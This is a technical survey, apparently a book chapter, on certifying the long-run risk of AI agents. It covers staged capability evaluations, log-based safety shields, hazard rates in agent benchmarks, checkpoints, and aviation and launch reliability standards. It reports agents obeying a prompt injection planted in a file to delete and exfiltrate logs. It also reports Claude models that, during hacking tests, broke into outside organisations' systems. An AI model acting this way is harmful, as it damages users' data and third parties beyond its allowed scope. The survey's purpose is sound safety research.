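Testers can save most of this effort when a loss needs several events in a row. The record-moving agent loses the records only if a careful step damages them and the repairs then fail. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out what a tester can conclude from such stages. They study evaluations of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources for itself. The tester starts the agent from a prepared state at each stage, and a "clean sheet" means that the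 agent never passes any stage.

Suppose there are $k$ stages, the agent passes stage $i$ with probability $p_i$, and any failed attempt sends it back to the start. It can then finish only through an uninterrupted series of $k$ successes. In $B$ attempts there are $B-k+1$ places for that series to begin, so by Boole's inequality

$$\Pr(\text{finish within } B \text{ attempts}) \le (B-k+1)\,p_1p_2\cdots p_k.$$

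The record-moving agent "passes" the two stages when it damages the records and then loses them during repair. A successful repair returns the agent to W, so the formula applies. With $n$ clean tests of each stage, the largest product $p_1p_2$ that a tester cannot rule out is about $(1.5/n)^2$. Certifying a risk of at most 5% over 4,800 careful steps therefore takes about 465 clean tests of each stage, or 930 in total, compared with 288,000 for direct testing. The agent in the example would almost certainly fail this test too, because its repairs lose the records about 1% of the time and the probability that all 465 succeed is below 1%.

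The saving depends on whether a clean attempt undoes earlier breakages. Suppose there are two backups, each with a 0.32% chance of breaking per attempt to use it, and nobody replaces them when they break. If the second is used once the first breaks, both are practically certain to break within 4,800 attempts. If one clean attempt restored everything, the chance of two breakages in a row over those attempts would be about 5%.

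Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a published evaluation by Phuong and colleagues (2024), in which two Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four stages. They calculate how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, their formula gives 169 attempts, and a computer search raises this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same forty results support only ten attempts.

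The calculation requires that the chance of passing each stage stay below its tested limit, whatever happened earlier in the run. A shared cause, such as a hidden feature of some runs that lets the agent pass every stage, breaks this condition. The prepared states may also be harder than those the agent reaches by itself. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues do not test for either problem, and they cite work by Højmark and colleagues (2024) in which estimates from separate stages were sometimes below the success rate on the whole task.

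### From logs to a certificate

Baheri and Wei go further and estimate the outcome of every action in every state from ordinary logs of an AI agent at work. In their file-system test, the state consists of four yes-or-no facts: whether the agent is in a protected directory, whether it can write there, whether someone has confirmed the change, and whether the agent has already issued a destructive call. The agent can always halt, which hands control to a human.

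For each state-action pair, the method counts how often each next state occurred in the first $n_0$ logged outcomes and discards any later ones. Engineers must fix $n_0$ before looking at the logs, because the usual formulas for sampling error assume that the results did not influence the sample size. The number of times an agent reaches a state depends on what happened to it earlier, so using every record could violate this assumption. If a pair has fewer than $n_0$ records, the method assumes each listed outcome could have any probability.

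Around each estimate the method draws a ball containing all the sets of probabilities that the logs cannot rule out. It measures distance by adding up the absolute differences between the probabilities, and the ball's radius is

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n_0}\ln\!\left(\frac{(2^k-2)\,R}{\delta}\right)},$$

where $k$ is the number of outcomes on the engineers' list for that action and $R$ is the number of state-action pairs with uncertain outcomes. Since raising one probability means lowering another, the true probability of the worst outcome can exceed the estimate by at most $\beta/2$. With confidence 1−δ, every ball contains the true probabilities at once.

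The risk calculation is then the backward recursion for reaching a target, with two opponents. Let $\bar V_j(s)$ be the highest risk of reaching an unsafe state within $j$ steps. It is 1 in unsafe states and 0 after a halt, and elsewhere

$$\bar V_j(s) = \max_{a\ \text{allowed}}\ \max_{q\ \text{in the ball}}\ \sum_{s'} q(s')\,\bar V_{j-1}(s').$$

The first maximum is over the agents that the shield permits, and the second is over the probabilities that fit the logs. The theorem states that, with confidence 1−δ over the logs, every agent behind the shield reaches an unsafe state within $T$ steps with probability at most $\bar V_T(s)$. The proof is by backward induction. If the balls contain the true probabilities, each maximum is at least as large as the value under the actual agent and the true probabilities.

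Whether the balls contain the truth does not depend on the agent or the shield, so the company can replace its language model without recalculating, and can use the same logs to choose the shield and to certify it. To build the shield, Baheri and Wei start with every action allowed and remove one at a time, preferring to remove those that add a lot of risk and that the task seldom needs, until the bound meets the budget. In the worst case only halting is left, which always meets the budget.

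Suppose the company has logged a million careful steps and 10,000 repairs, most of the repairs on test copies that it damaged on purpose. Suppose the logged frequencies also happen to equal the true ones. If δ is 5% and four actions have uncertain outcomes, the worst case raises the chance of damage per careful step from 0.1% to 0.26%, and the chance that repairs end in a loss from 1.04% to 2.9%. If only careful steps and repairs are allowed, a 5% budget covers about 670 careful steps, compared with 4,800 when the probabilities were known.

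Each step of a run can add at most the largest radius to the gap between the certified risk and the true worst case. With $M$ logged episodes covering all the relevant pairs, the gap for a run of $T$ steps is therefore at most proportional to $T/\sqrt{M}$. Doubling the run length without loosening this bound takes four times as many logged episodes.

The bound can also loosen when the state leaves out relevant history. Let η be the largest distance between the outcome probabilities of the same action in the same state after two different histories. Enlarging every ball by η keeps the theorem valid and raises the bound by at most $T\eta/2$, which can be large on long runs. For example, if a repair loses the records 2% of the time after an earlier repair and 1% otherwise, η is 0.02. Over 1,000 steps, the formula allows an increase of ten, or 1,000 percentage points, although the true risk would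 at most double.

### Tests of the certificate

The first two experiments use a seven-by-seven grid with a block of nine unsafe cells in the middle. An agent crosses from corner to corner in at most 16 moves, and 16% of moves slip. The true probabilities are known, so Baheri and Wei can compare the certificate with the exact risk.

A shield built from 12,000 logged episodes with a risk budget of 10% had a certified risk of 7.2%. The exact risk for the worst permitted agent was 0.9%, and a simulated adversary reached the unsafe block in 1.0% of 40,000 episodes. Most of the gap between the certified and exact risks comes from limited data. For the same shield, the certified risk was 18.9% with 3,000 episodes and 2.3% with 120,000. Discarding surplus records also made the shield more restrictive. It forbade 50.5% of the available moves, and would have forbidden 25.5% if it could have used all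 the records.

In the second experiment, Baheri and Wei tested their claim of 95% confidence by drawing 100 separate datasets at each of two sizes and building a new shield from each. The true risk was within the certified bound every time. By the 3/n rule, 100 successes show that the method fails on at most about 3% of datasets of that kind, which is consistent with the claim.

The file-system test covers the case where the logs contain no accidents. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that never took either of the two routes to harm. One route is to change permissions in the production directory before confirmation and then write or delete there. The other is to delete files elsewhere and then send data out. The table compares five shields built from the same logs, with results averaged over 200 repetitions.

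| Shield | Certified risk | Risk with an adversarial agent | Actions forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the logged frequencies as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the agent that made the logs | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids anything seen fewer than 10 times | none | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian intervals | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The first shield gave unseen events a probability of zero, so it certified the agent as safe and blocked nothing. Baheri and Wei's shield treated an action that never appeared in the logs as able to produce any outcome on its list, and blocked the action if any of those outcomes could lead to harm. A competent agent completed 99% of its tasks under all five shields.

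They then put language models behind the same shield without rebuilding it. They tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models, each at two randomness settings. With the scripted agent, this made seven controllers, and each ran 150 episodes. In 39 of the 150, the agent read a file containing a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. When a model made a forbidden call, the shield blocked it and asked the model to try again. The table shows results for the language models at the less random setting.

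| Controller | Unsafe episodes without shield | Unsafe episodes with shield | Tasks completed without shield | Tasks completed with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The largest model obeyed the hidden instruction in 31 of its 39 attacked episodes, and the shield stopped every attempt. The mid-sized model tended to change permissions before asking for confirmation. When the shield blocked this, the model went back for the confirmation and completed far more tasks.

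None of the 1,050 shielded episodes was unsafe. By themselves, these results show only that the rate of unsafe episodes is below about 0.29% averaged across controllers, and below 2% for each controller separately. At a rate of 0.29%, a company running 1,000 episodes would have a 94% chance of at least one unsafe episode. For the 39 attacked episodes of a single model, the bound is 7.4%. The certificate gives a much stronger guarantee, but only if its assumptions hold, and the episodes can't rule out violations of those assumptions that cause unsafe episodes at rates below these bounds.

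In the fourth experiment, Baheri and Wei checked for missing history by testing, for each state-action pair with enough data, whether the outcome still depended on the previous state. They found no significant dependence in any of the 160 pairs on the grid or the 15 in the file system. When they removed the fact about confirmation from the state, the test flagged four of seven pairs.

This test is weak protection for a certificate. In the file system, the largest difference Baheri and Wei measured was 0.08, and chance alone would often produce differences of up to 0.20. Even a real difference of 0.08 could add 40 percentage points to the bound over ten steps. To keep the addition below one point, η must be below 0.002, which is far smaller than the test can detect. Baheri and Wei accept that the test can refute a choice of facts but never confirm one. They advise engineers who revise the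 facts after a failed test to certify the new version on fresh logs.

### Shields that learn the probabilities

Other researchers have adapted the shields of the last two sections to use estimated probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends the shield that passes on a risk allowance. The allowances it passes on must now average no more than the current one under the worst probabilities that fit the data. Suppose that, based on the logs, the chance of losing the records in a repair could be as high as 2%, with 94% of repairs leading to W. An agent that starts with a 5% allowance and passes it on equally, as before, has 3.0% left after one damage and repair, compared with 4.0% when the probability was known to be 1%.

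With the chosen confidence, every policy that this shield accepts is safe. The shield also accepts every policy that is safe under all the probabilities still considered possible, so it becomes less restrictive as samples accumulate. The same research group found that shields that treat estimates as exact can exceed the risk limit.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* trains an agent only on a fixed dataset produced by an earlier policy. It puts an interval around each transition probability, and a shield blocks any action whose worst-case chance of reaching the target safely falls below a threshold. In most tests on four simulated problems, the shield improved average and worst-case performance, with the largest gains when data were scarce. The shield does not account for risk already taken, so its confidence applies to the threshold at each state and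 not to the total risk of a run.

A shield can also improve while the agent works. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the designers know which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. The method starts with a very cautious shield and rebuilds it from the accumulated data every 1,000 episodes.

A shield can be too cautious to learn, because it blocks untried actions and the agent then never tries them. To avoid this, the agent picked a completely random action on 5% of its steps, regardless of the shield. When these random choices were limited to allowed actions, the agent settled on the first acceptable route it found and missed better ones in two of five environments. The shield does not protect against the risk of this exploration. The default estimation method also has no guarantee for a finite amount of data, and the version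 that does was often too cautious to be useful.

The shield greatly reduced accidents in some environments. In one where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the final policy crashed in 99.2% of episodes without a shield and in about 4% with the adaptive shield. In an aircraft collision problem, the adaptive shield left an 8.3% risk, above its 5% threshold. The shield had mostly used its fallback rule for states where no action is acceptable, and the agent stayed on a familiar route because the intervals there were narrower.

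How far ahead the shield looked mattered as much as the data. In another environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one where it might slip. Both roads take 100 steps. Shields that looked 75 steps ahead or fewer let the agent take the dangerous road, which ended badly in 40.1% of episodes. With shields that looked 100 or more steps ahead, the agent took the safe road every time.

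### Samples and an unlimited horizon

No finite log can contain an endless run, so a guarantee for all time needs something besides samples. Wu and colleagues use samples only for the path to an invariant set, which they calculate beforehand from the system's equations and the range of possible disturbances.

For the journey they look for a function $h$ that is positive in the region they want to certify and at most zero outside the safe set. Until the system reaches the invariant set, $h$ must grow at each step by at least a fixed factor γ greater than 1. A system on which this holds cannot leave the safe set, because $h$ stays positive. It also cannot wander for long, because $h$ has a largest value $H$. Starting from a state where $h$ is at least $b$, it arrives within

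$$K = \left\lfloor \log_\gamma \frac{H}{b} \right\rfloor + 1$$

steps. The computer requires growth only for the disturbances in the sample. Let $m$ be the number of adjustable coefficients in $h$. If the sample contains at least

$$M \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + m\right)$$

disturbances, then with confidence 1−δ a new disturbance breaks the growth condition with probability at most ε, from any state in the certified region. The system therefore reaches the invariant set, and stays safe forever, with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^K$.

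In Wu and colleagues' disc example, the invariant set covers 10% of the safe region, and no method that requires safety under every disturbance can enlarge it. They set ε to 3% and the confidence to 99.9%. They chose $h$ from polynomials of degree four, which have 15 coefficients in two variables, and their computation adds one more unknown, so the formula requires 1,528 samples. The certified region grew to 86.9% of the safe region. From one point a little under halfway to the edge, the guaranteed chance of staying safe forever is 94.1%, or $0.97^2$, since the system needs at most two steps to reach the invariant set. From states that may need 15 steps, it is 63%.

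For a function fixed in advance, the 3/n rule adjusted to 99.9% confidence would need about 230 clean samples. Most of the extra samples are needed because the function is fitted to the data, and each adjustable parameter adds another 67. An earlier method for finite horizons certifies nearly the whole disc, but its bound shrinks by a factor of 0.97 at each step and is close to zero after 100 steps.

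The results were similar in nine test systems, although a large certified region can have a weak guarantee. In the largest system, which had six dimensions, Wu and colleagues certified practically the whole safe region, but only 19% of it with a lifetime probability of at least 80%. In simulations of a predator-and-prey model, a new disturbance met the growth condition more than 99.6% of the time, consistent with the guarantee of 97%.

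The method needs exact equations for the system. It also needs a range of disturbances obtained from a source other than the samples, because 1,528 sampled gusts are little help in determining the strongest gust possible.

### What has to be true besides the data

Baheri and Wei's logs must cover the actions the agent needs, though they need not contain any accidents. The actions used for an abort are often the least common. An ordinary log of 100,000 careful steps contains only about 100 repairs. With so few, the worst-case estimate of the chance that repairs lose the records is about 19%, while the true chance is 1.04%. A shield with a tight budget would then probably forbid the agent to do anything that could lead to D. Companies can avoid this by rehearsing aborts on test copies and adding the results to the logs.

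The environment must also stay the same. Baheri and Wei exclude changes to the tools, the permissions, or the definition of harm, as well as environments that respond differently to different agents. If a database update changed how transfers fail, the old records would no longer describe the system, and the company would have to collect new ones.

Engineers must list every outcome that an action can have, because leaving one out invalidates the guarantee. Listing extra outcomes keeps the guarantee valid but enlarges the balls. On the grid, listing every state as a possible outcome of every move roughly doubled the radius. Over a long run, even one extra outcome can greatly reduce the number of steps the guarantee covers. If the engineers of the record-moving agent cannot rule out that a careful step leads directly to L, the balls allow this outcome a probability of up to 0.18% per step,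 even after a million steps in which it never happened. The 5% budget then covers 28 careful steps, down from 670. Methods that treat unseen outcomes more precisely would give a much tighter bound, since by the 3/n rule a million steps without the outcome bound its probability at about three in a million.

Finally, the halt has to work from every state that is not already unsafe. Suppose the engineers wrongly assume that it works from D, and the shield allows the agent only to take careful steps and to halt at the first damage. No listed outcome leads to L, so the certified risk is zero regardless of the number of logs, but the real risk over 1,000 careful steps is the 6.3% calculated earlier. Thirty tests of the halt in D would have about a 96% chance of revealing the problem.

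## What tests of AI agents show about long runs

Logs of a company's own agent can support a certificate for that agent, but published tests of AI agents measure whether an agent finished its task. A record-moving agent that stops early in W and calls a human has failed its task, but the records are safe. Another agent might finish the task and send the records to a stranger on the way. Task failures therefore do not show how large the hazard of reaching a lost state is. They are better evidence of whether that hazard is higher at late steps than at early ones, because an agent that builds on its own mistake can end up failing its task or reaching a lost state. Even so, applying the pattern of task failures to lost states is an assumption.

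### Success on longer tasks

Khanal and colleagues tested 10 openly available models on 396 tasks, sorted by how long a person would need. Each model tried each task three times under each of two control programs, for 23,392 completed runs. The table shows results under the simpler program. Partial credit is the weighted share of a task's parts that the agent completed.

| Task length | Time a person needs | Mean success | Partial credit, software | Partial credit, documents |
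|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Medium | 5–30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Long | 30–120 minutes | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Very long | 120 minutes or more | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.71 |

The agents worked on fresh copies of the files, so a failed run could not damage the originals. The researchers stopped any run that repeated the same call three times within six steps. Such a run will usually have failed its task, but an operator would still want it stopped.

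Khanal and colleagues' evidence that success falls faster than a constant hazard predicts comes from models such as Qwen3 30B, which completed 75.8% of the short tasks. The researchers count a long task as four short ones, so a constant hazard predicts that the model would complete $0.758^4$, or 33.0%, of the long tasks. It completed only 22.2%.

This is weak evidence. The success rate on short tasks has a margin of error of 8.6 points, and that alone means the prediction could be anywhere from 20% to 51%. Qwen3 30B is also one of only two models that did worse on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. The other eight did better, and Mistral Small 3.2 completed 62.6% against a prediction of 29.5%. On medium tasks, counted as two short ones, six of the ten models fell below the prediction, one of them only slightly.

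The comparison also depends on the factor of four. That factor suits software engineering, where a typical short task takes 4 to 6 tool calls and a long one 15 to 25. But a long task is at least six times as long as a short one when measured in human time. A constant hazard per minute then predicts at most 19% for Qwen3 30B, so the same 22.2% would be a slower decline than expected. In document processing, a task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 calls, hardly more than a short one, which probably explains why the scores there barely fell.

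### Longer or harder

Long tasks may also be harder than short ones at every step, which alone would make success fall. The results suggest that the tasks differ in more than length. Llama 3.3 70B completed 37.4% of the long tasks and 54.5% of the very long ones. If length were the only difference, success could not rise with it, because an agent has to get through the first part of a run before it can complete the rest.

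GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first part of the task in 1% of its runs on short tasks and 25% of its runs on very long ones. Khanal and colleagues read this as a sign that errors cluster within a run. But later steps cannot cause a failure in the first part, so the first parts of the very long tasks were probably longer or harder than those of the short tasks.

The same doubt applies to a larger body of data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time explained METR's results well. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned this view because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted the data with a Weibull curve, which gives the probability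 of completing a task that takes a person $t$ minutes as

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}.$$

Here $s$ sets the scale. The hazard is constant if $k = 1$, rises during the task if $k > 1$, and falls if $k < 1$. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ for AI agents were around 0.6.

The shape matters most where operators need high reliability. Suppose an agent completes half of all tasks that take a person ten hours. If the hazard is constant, it completes 99% of tasks that take about nine minutes, but if $k$ is 0.6, it reaches 99% only on tasks of about half a minute. The type of curve METR uses fits slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% task length twenty times as long as the Weibull estimate. Ord therefore considers task lengths at 99% reliability very uncertain.

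*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* describes another model, one that doesn't use steps. It treats a task's duration as a difficulty rating, much like a chess opponent's rating, and explains the data about as well as a constant hazard does.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like these cannot show whether the hazard within a task falls. A mixture of easy and hard tasks makes the average hazard fall even if the hazard within each task is constant, as in the earlier example where half the tasks had no hazard. Zhao shows that the Weibull curves Hamilton fitted, with $k$ below 1, could come even from tasks whose hazard rises.

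Running the same tasks several times shows how much their difficulty varies for an agent. Khanal and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o completed 61% of customer-service tasks on one attempt and 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard for GPT-4o, it would have completed only $0.61^8$, or 1.9%, eight times in a row, so some tasks must have been much easier than others.

In Zhao's model, each task has a difficulty $Z$, and an agent completes it with probability $e^{-Z(t/s)^k}$. Two independent runs of the same task both succeed with the square of this probability, which is

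$$\left(e^{-Z(t/s)^k}\right)^2 = e^{-Z\left(2^{1/k}\,t/s\right)^k}.$$

Two successes on tasks of the same length are therefore as likely as one success on a task $2^{1/k}$ times as long. This factor is 2 for a constant hazard ($k = 1$), 4 if $k$ is one half, and about 1.4 if $k$ is 2. A tester can estimate the factor by comparing the two success curves.

Zhao applied the method to METR's two public releases, which contain more than 41,000 and 24,000 runs. In the main analyses, no model had a 95% interval entirely above 2, so the data do not support a falling hazard within tasks. For the five strongest models in the older release, the interval lay entirely below 2, which suggests that the hazard rises. This held even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, so that a breakdown affecting a whole batch would not count as agreement. Results from the newer release are less clear. Zhao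 could make the comparison across batches for five of its strongest models, and three of them had intervals entirely below 2. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten strongest models had an interval entirely below 2.

These results assume that runs are independent and that the mix of difficulties does not change with task length, and the data cannot confirm either. An estimate of $k$ above 1 could mean that later parts of a task are riskier or that difficulty grows faster than the time a person needs. To tell these apart, testers would have to run the same task at several lengths. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, likewise calls independent errors at a constant rate "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

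### Accuracy within a run

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models on artificial tasks that varied in length from 2 to 32 steps. In three of the four kinds of task, a step was one instruction, such as an operation on an account balance, a new value for a variable, or an edit to a short piece of text. In the fourth, a step was one tool call that revealed the next link of a hidden chain. In the longer runs, the share of steps the agents got right fell from 0.58 in the first third of the run to 0.44 in the last third.

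Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard. But unlike a hazard, this average apparently includes steps taken after the first error, and Mittal found that agents rarely recovered from one, so a constant hazard would also make the average fall. For example, an agent with a 5% chance of a permanent error at each step would be right 95% of the time at step 1 and 21% of the time at step 30. A constant hazard was the best fit to overall success in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success stayed high up to a certain length and then dropped sharply.

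On the hidden chain, seven of the nine models succeeded every time at two steps, and none succeeded more than a third of the time at sixteen. Qwen2.5-72B found the end of the chain every time at four steps, 87% of the time at eight, and 13% at sixteen. If the chance of failure were the same at every step, the eight-step result would imply 76% at sixteen. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the lengths at which they failed are a poor guide to newer agents.

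Mittal's forecasts for longer tasks are unreliable. The forecast success rate over eight steps is 42%, based on an average accuracy of 0.61 per step, but $0.61^8$ is about 2%.

Better evidence that one error leads to another comes from repeated runs of the same task. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a study that controlled for the model and the task. After an agent made a tool call off the usual path, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to stray too.

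Mittal also tested shortening the agent's record of the run so far, as many companies do to save money, and success then fell faster as tasks got longer. *The Horizon Gap* describes a further danger for safety. A summary that keeps only what the task needs may drop the safety instructions the agent received at the start, because they seldom come up until the agent breaks them. The agent might then keep completing its tasks while its risk of causing a loss rose, and a test of task success would not detect the change.

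### Many agents under one limit

When a company runs many agents, each can stay within its own limit while together they exceed the company's. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated fifty purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to 50,000 dollars. The company could recover 75% of an order's value on average, and it accepted at most 250,000 dollars of unrecoverable exposure over a trading day. For one stretch of 50 time steps out of 1,000, a shared price alert made every agent a hundred times as likely to buy.

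Every order passed its own check, but the total exceeded the company's limit in all 300 simulated runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit. The total stayed within the limit with ten agents, but reached 9.7 times the limit with two hundred and 48 times with a thousand. It grew in proportion to the number of agents because no check compared it with the limit.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler then added a shared account. Before each order, it charged 52% of the order's value, because the unrecoverable part is smaller than that in 95% of cases. It refused any order that would take the total over the limit. This is the running total suggested earlier for the record-moving agent, but it counts money and covers a whole group. The company stayed within its limit in all 300 runs and used about 48% of it on average, regardless of group size. By the 3/n rule, 300 runs without a failure are still consistent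 with a failure rate of about 1%.

The account allowed all routine orders before the alert but only 14% of the orders during it. A simpler rule, which halted all the agents once observed losses reached the limit, did worse because it acted only after those losses had become irreversible. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when they were observed immediately and at 2.2 times the limit when they were observed 50 steps late.

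The shared account is only as good as its prices, as the researchers acknowledge. They tested several ways for the prices to be wrong:

| Condition | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|
| Correct charges | 0% |
| Charges at half the correct level | 32% |
| Agents pass off final transfers as refundable | 77% |
| A shared event cuts average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same event, with charges raised five steps after it starts | 39% |

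Charges that are too high also do harm, but operators notice because the account rejects orders. With charges at four times the correct level, the agents could place only 5% of the order value they proposed. When charges are too low, operators get no warning until losses occur.

The amounts depend on parameters the researchers chose, and the simulated agents were not language models. To check whether real agents react alike to a shared cause, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests. When agents with different tasks met the same planted instruction, an average of 84% took the same outside action. Losses across a company's agents may therefore come all at once, as in the earlier example of the faulty update.

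### Restoring a saved state

When a run fails, operators often return to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the work. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) shows that an exact copy can still be the wrong place to resume. Suppose an agent saves a document that has passed its checks, then edits it and saves a second version that fails them. If a later step fails, a rule that restores the newest checkpoint brings back the rejected version.

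Zhang and Liu built four scripted cases of this kind. The newest-checkpoint rule gave the wrong version in all four, while searching for the latest approved version gave the right one each time. They repeated the comparison with 20 documents that a language model had written and saved as real files, and got the same result for all 20.

In all of these runs, the software restored the chosen version exactly, and the agent then produced a correct final document. A tester who checked only the restored files or the finished work would have found nothing wrong. In the worked example, a perfect copy of the records taken in D is still damaged, and stopping from there is as risky as before.

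Restoring a checkpoint saves work. In eight-step tasks that failed at the last step, restarting from the beginning took 16 actions in total, while restoring the latest good version took nine.

A good checkpoint may still leave an agent with no safe next action. If the agent has sent a payment request and does not know whether it went through, restoring the old files and trying again could pay twice. Zhang and Liu tested this with 18 cases, each run twice. In a third of the cases, the software had to continue. In another third, the approval of the saved version had expired, and in the rest, an unresolved outside effect ruled out every way of continuing. The software made the right decision in all 36 runs.

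The researchers wrote the rules and supplied the facts, so these perfect scores show that the software followed its rules, but not that a company could write the right rules for an open-ended task or that an agent would know about every outside effect.

Zhang and Liu also simulated an attack that replaced part of the software and made a change the policy did not allow. A copy of the policy kept out of the attacker's reach revealed the violation afterwards but did not prevent or reverse the change.

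### Effects that outlast the halt

An incident in 2026 shows the same limit outside a laboratory model. Anthropic was testing the hacking skills of its Claude models when some of them reached the internet and broke into the systems of three outside organisations. The company reports that it ran the tests on equipment with no access to its own sensitive systems. That separation protected Anthropic but not the three organisations. The models also ran without the monitoring that Anthropic usually adds when it releases a model.

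Anthropic began reviewing records of the tests on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and identified the three incidents the next day. The review covered more than 141,000 runs, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026). Three incidents in that many runs suggest a very small hazard per run, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the runs could reach the internet.

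Halting the tests could not undo what the models had already done in other organisations' systems. Baheri and Wei's assumption that halting ends safely would have failed here, because the harm lay outside the system that Anthropic could stop. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, four days after the halt, and reported reaching two of them.

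## Stating a risk budget for an abort guarantee

Engineers who build emergency systems for rockets, aircraft and chemical plants have long had to state how often those systems are allowed to fail. They use two measures, and an abort guarantee for an AI agent needs both.

### Failure on demand and failure per hour

Failure on demand is the probability that a device does not work when it is needed. It suits a device that is idle most of the time, such as a sprinkler or a stop button. Failure per hour is the rate at which a device in constant use breaks down, and it suits the steering of a car. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, applies failure on demand to functions needed at most about once a year, and failure per hour to functions needed more often or all the time.

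The record-moving agent depends on both kinds of device. Operators rarely call for an abort, so the share of aborts that fail is the relevant measure for that device. The shield checks every action, so its failure rate per step is the relevant measure.

Testing links the two measures. Suppose the abort mechanism breaks at random once in 10,000 hours on average, and nobody notices until the next test or the next abort. Let λ be the rate of breakage and τ the number of hours between tests. At $t$ hours after a test, the mechanism is broken with probability of about $\lambda t$. Averaged over the whole interval,

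$$\Pr(\text{mechanism fails on demand}) \approx \frac{\lambda\tau}{2}.$$

The probability that the mechanism fails when needed is 3.6% with monthly tests, 0.84% with weekly tests and 0.12% with daily ones. Testing daily instead of monthly cuts this probability by a factor of thirty without changing how the mechanism works.

The formula holds only if operators need the abort much less often than technicians test it. If they needed it every hour, they would discover each breakage at the next abort, long before the next test. On average, one abort would then fail every 10,000 hours, whatever the test schedule, and failures per hour would be the better measure.

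A latent failure is one that nobody notices when it happens. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, changed its rules for large aircraft in 2024 partly because of such failures. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) explains that under the old rules, an aircraft could be approved even if a latent failure and one other failure could together cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must now limit the probability of a catastrophe from two failures if either could stay hidden for more than one flight. An agent's stop procedure can have latent failures too. For example, the password it needs to close a database might expire without anyone noticing.

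### What US launch and aircraft rules require

US launch rules come close to a written abort guarantee. A rocket's flight safety system ends the flight if the rocket endangers people on the ground. FAA (2020) requires the most reliable class of these systems to have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence, both for the part on board and for any part elsewhere, such as a ground station. If both parts have to work, the abort may fail about 0.2% of the time, and by Boole's inequality we can only be sure of at least 90% confidence that both figures are right.

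By the 3/n rule, an operator who relied on testing alone would need about 3,000 successful trials in a row for each part to meet the 0.999 standard. The standard calls for design work and analysis as well as tests. The record-moving agent's abort from D fails 1.4% of the time within two steps, which is 14 times the failure rate the standard allows.

The required reliability depends on how much harm a failure could do. According to guidance in the Federal Register (2025), an operator that relies on flight abort needs the 0.999 system if some foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.01 casualties on average in areas the operator does not control. If the average is between 0.001 and 0.01, a less reliable system is enough. The FAA (2026) announced in March that all US launch and reentry licensing now comes under these rules.

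The launch rules also cover things that a reliability figure leaves out. The operator must validate the tracking data it would use to decide whether to abort, and check that flight conditions match those it designed for. It must specify who may order an abort, and be able to return the rocket to a safe state after an aborted countdown. A risk analysis must assume a constant hazard within each phase of flight unless there is clear and convincing evidence against it. This default would be hard to defend for AI agents, because public tests do not establish whether the hazard rises or falls during a task.

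Aircraft rules state risk limits in failures per hour. The table shows the limits in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which advises manufacturers on how to show that they comply with the rules.

| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
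| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

The limit means that a catastrophic failure is not expected during the whole working life of all aircraft of one type. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in total. A failure exactly at the limit would have about a 9% chance of occurring in that time. But the limit applies to each kind of catastrophic failure separately. If the design had a hundred kinds, all at the limit, there would be nine catastrophic failures on average.

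### Why testing alone cannot establish such rates

To show by testing that flight software causes a catastrophe at most once in a billion hours, a manufacturer would need to run it for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a catastrophe. With 10,000 copies running day and night, the test would take about 34 years, and changing the software during that time would mean starting again.

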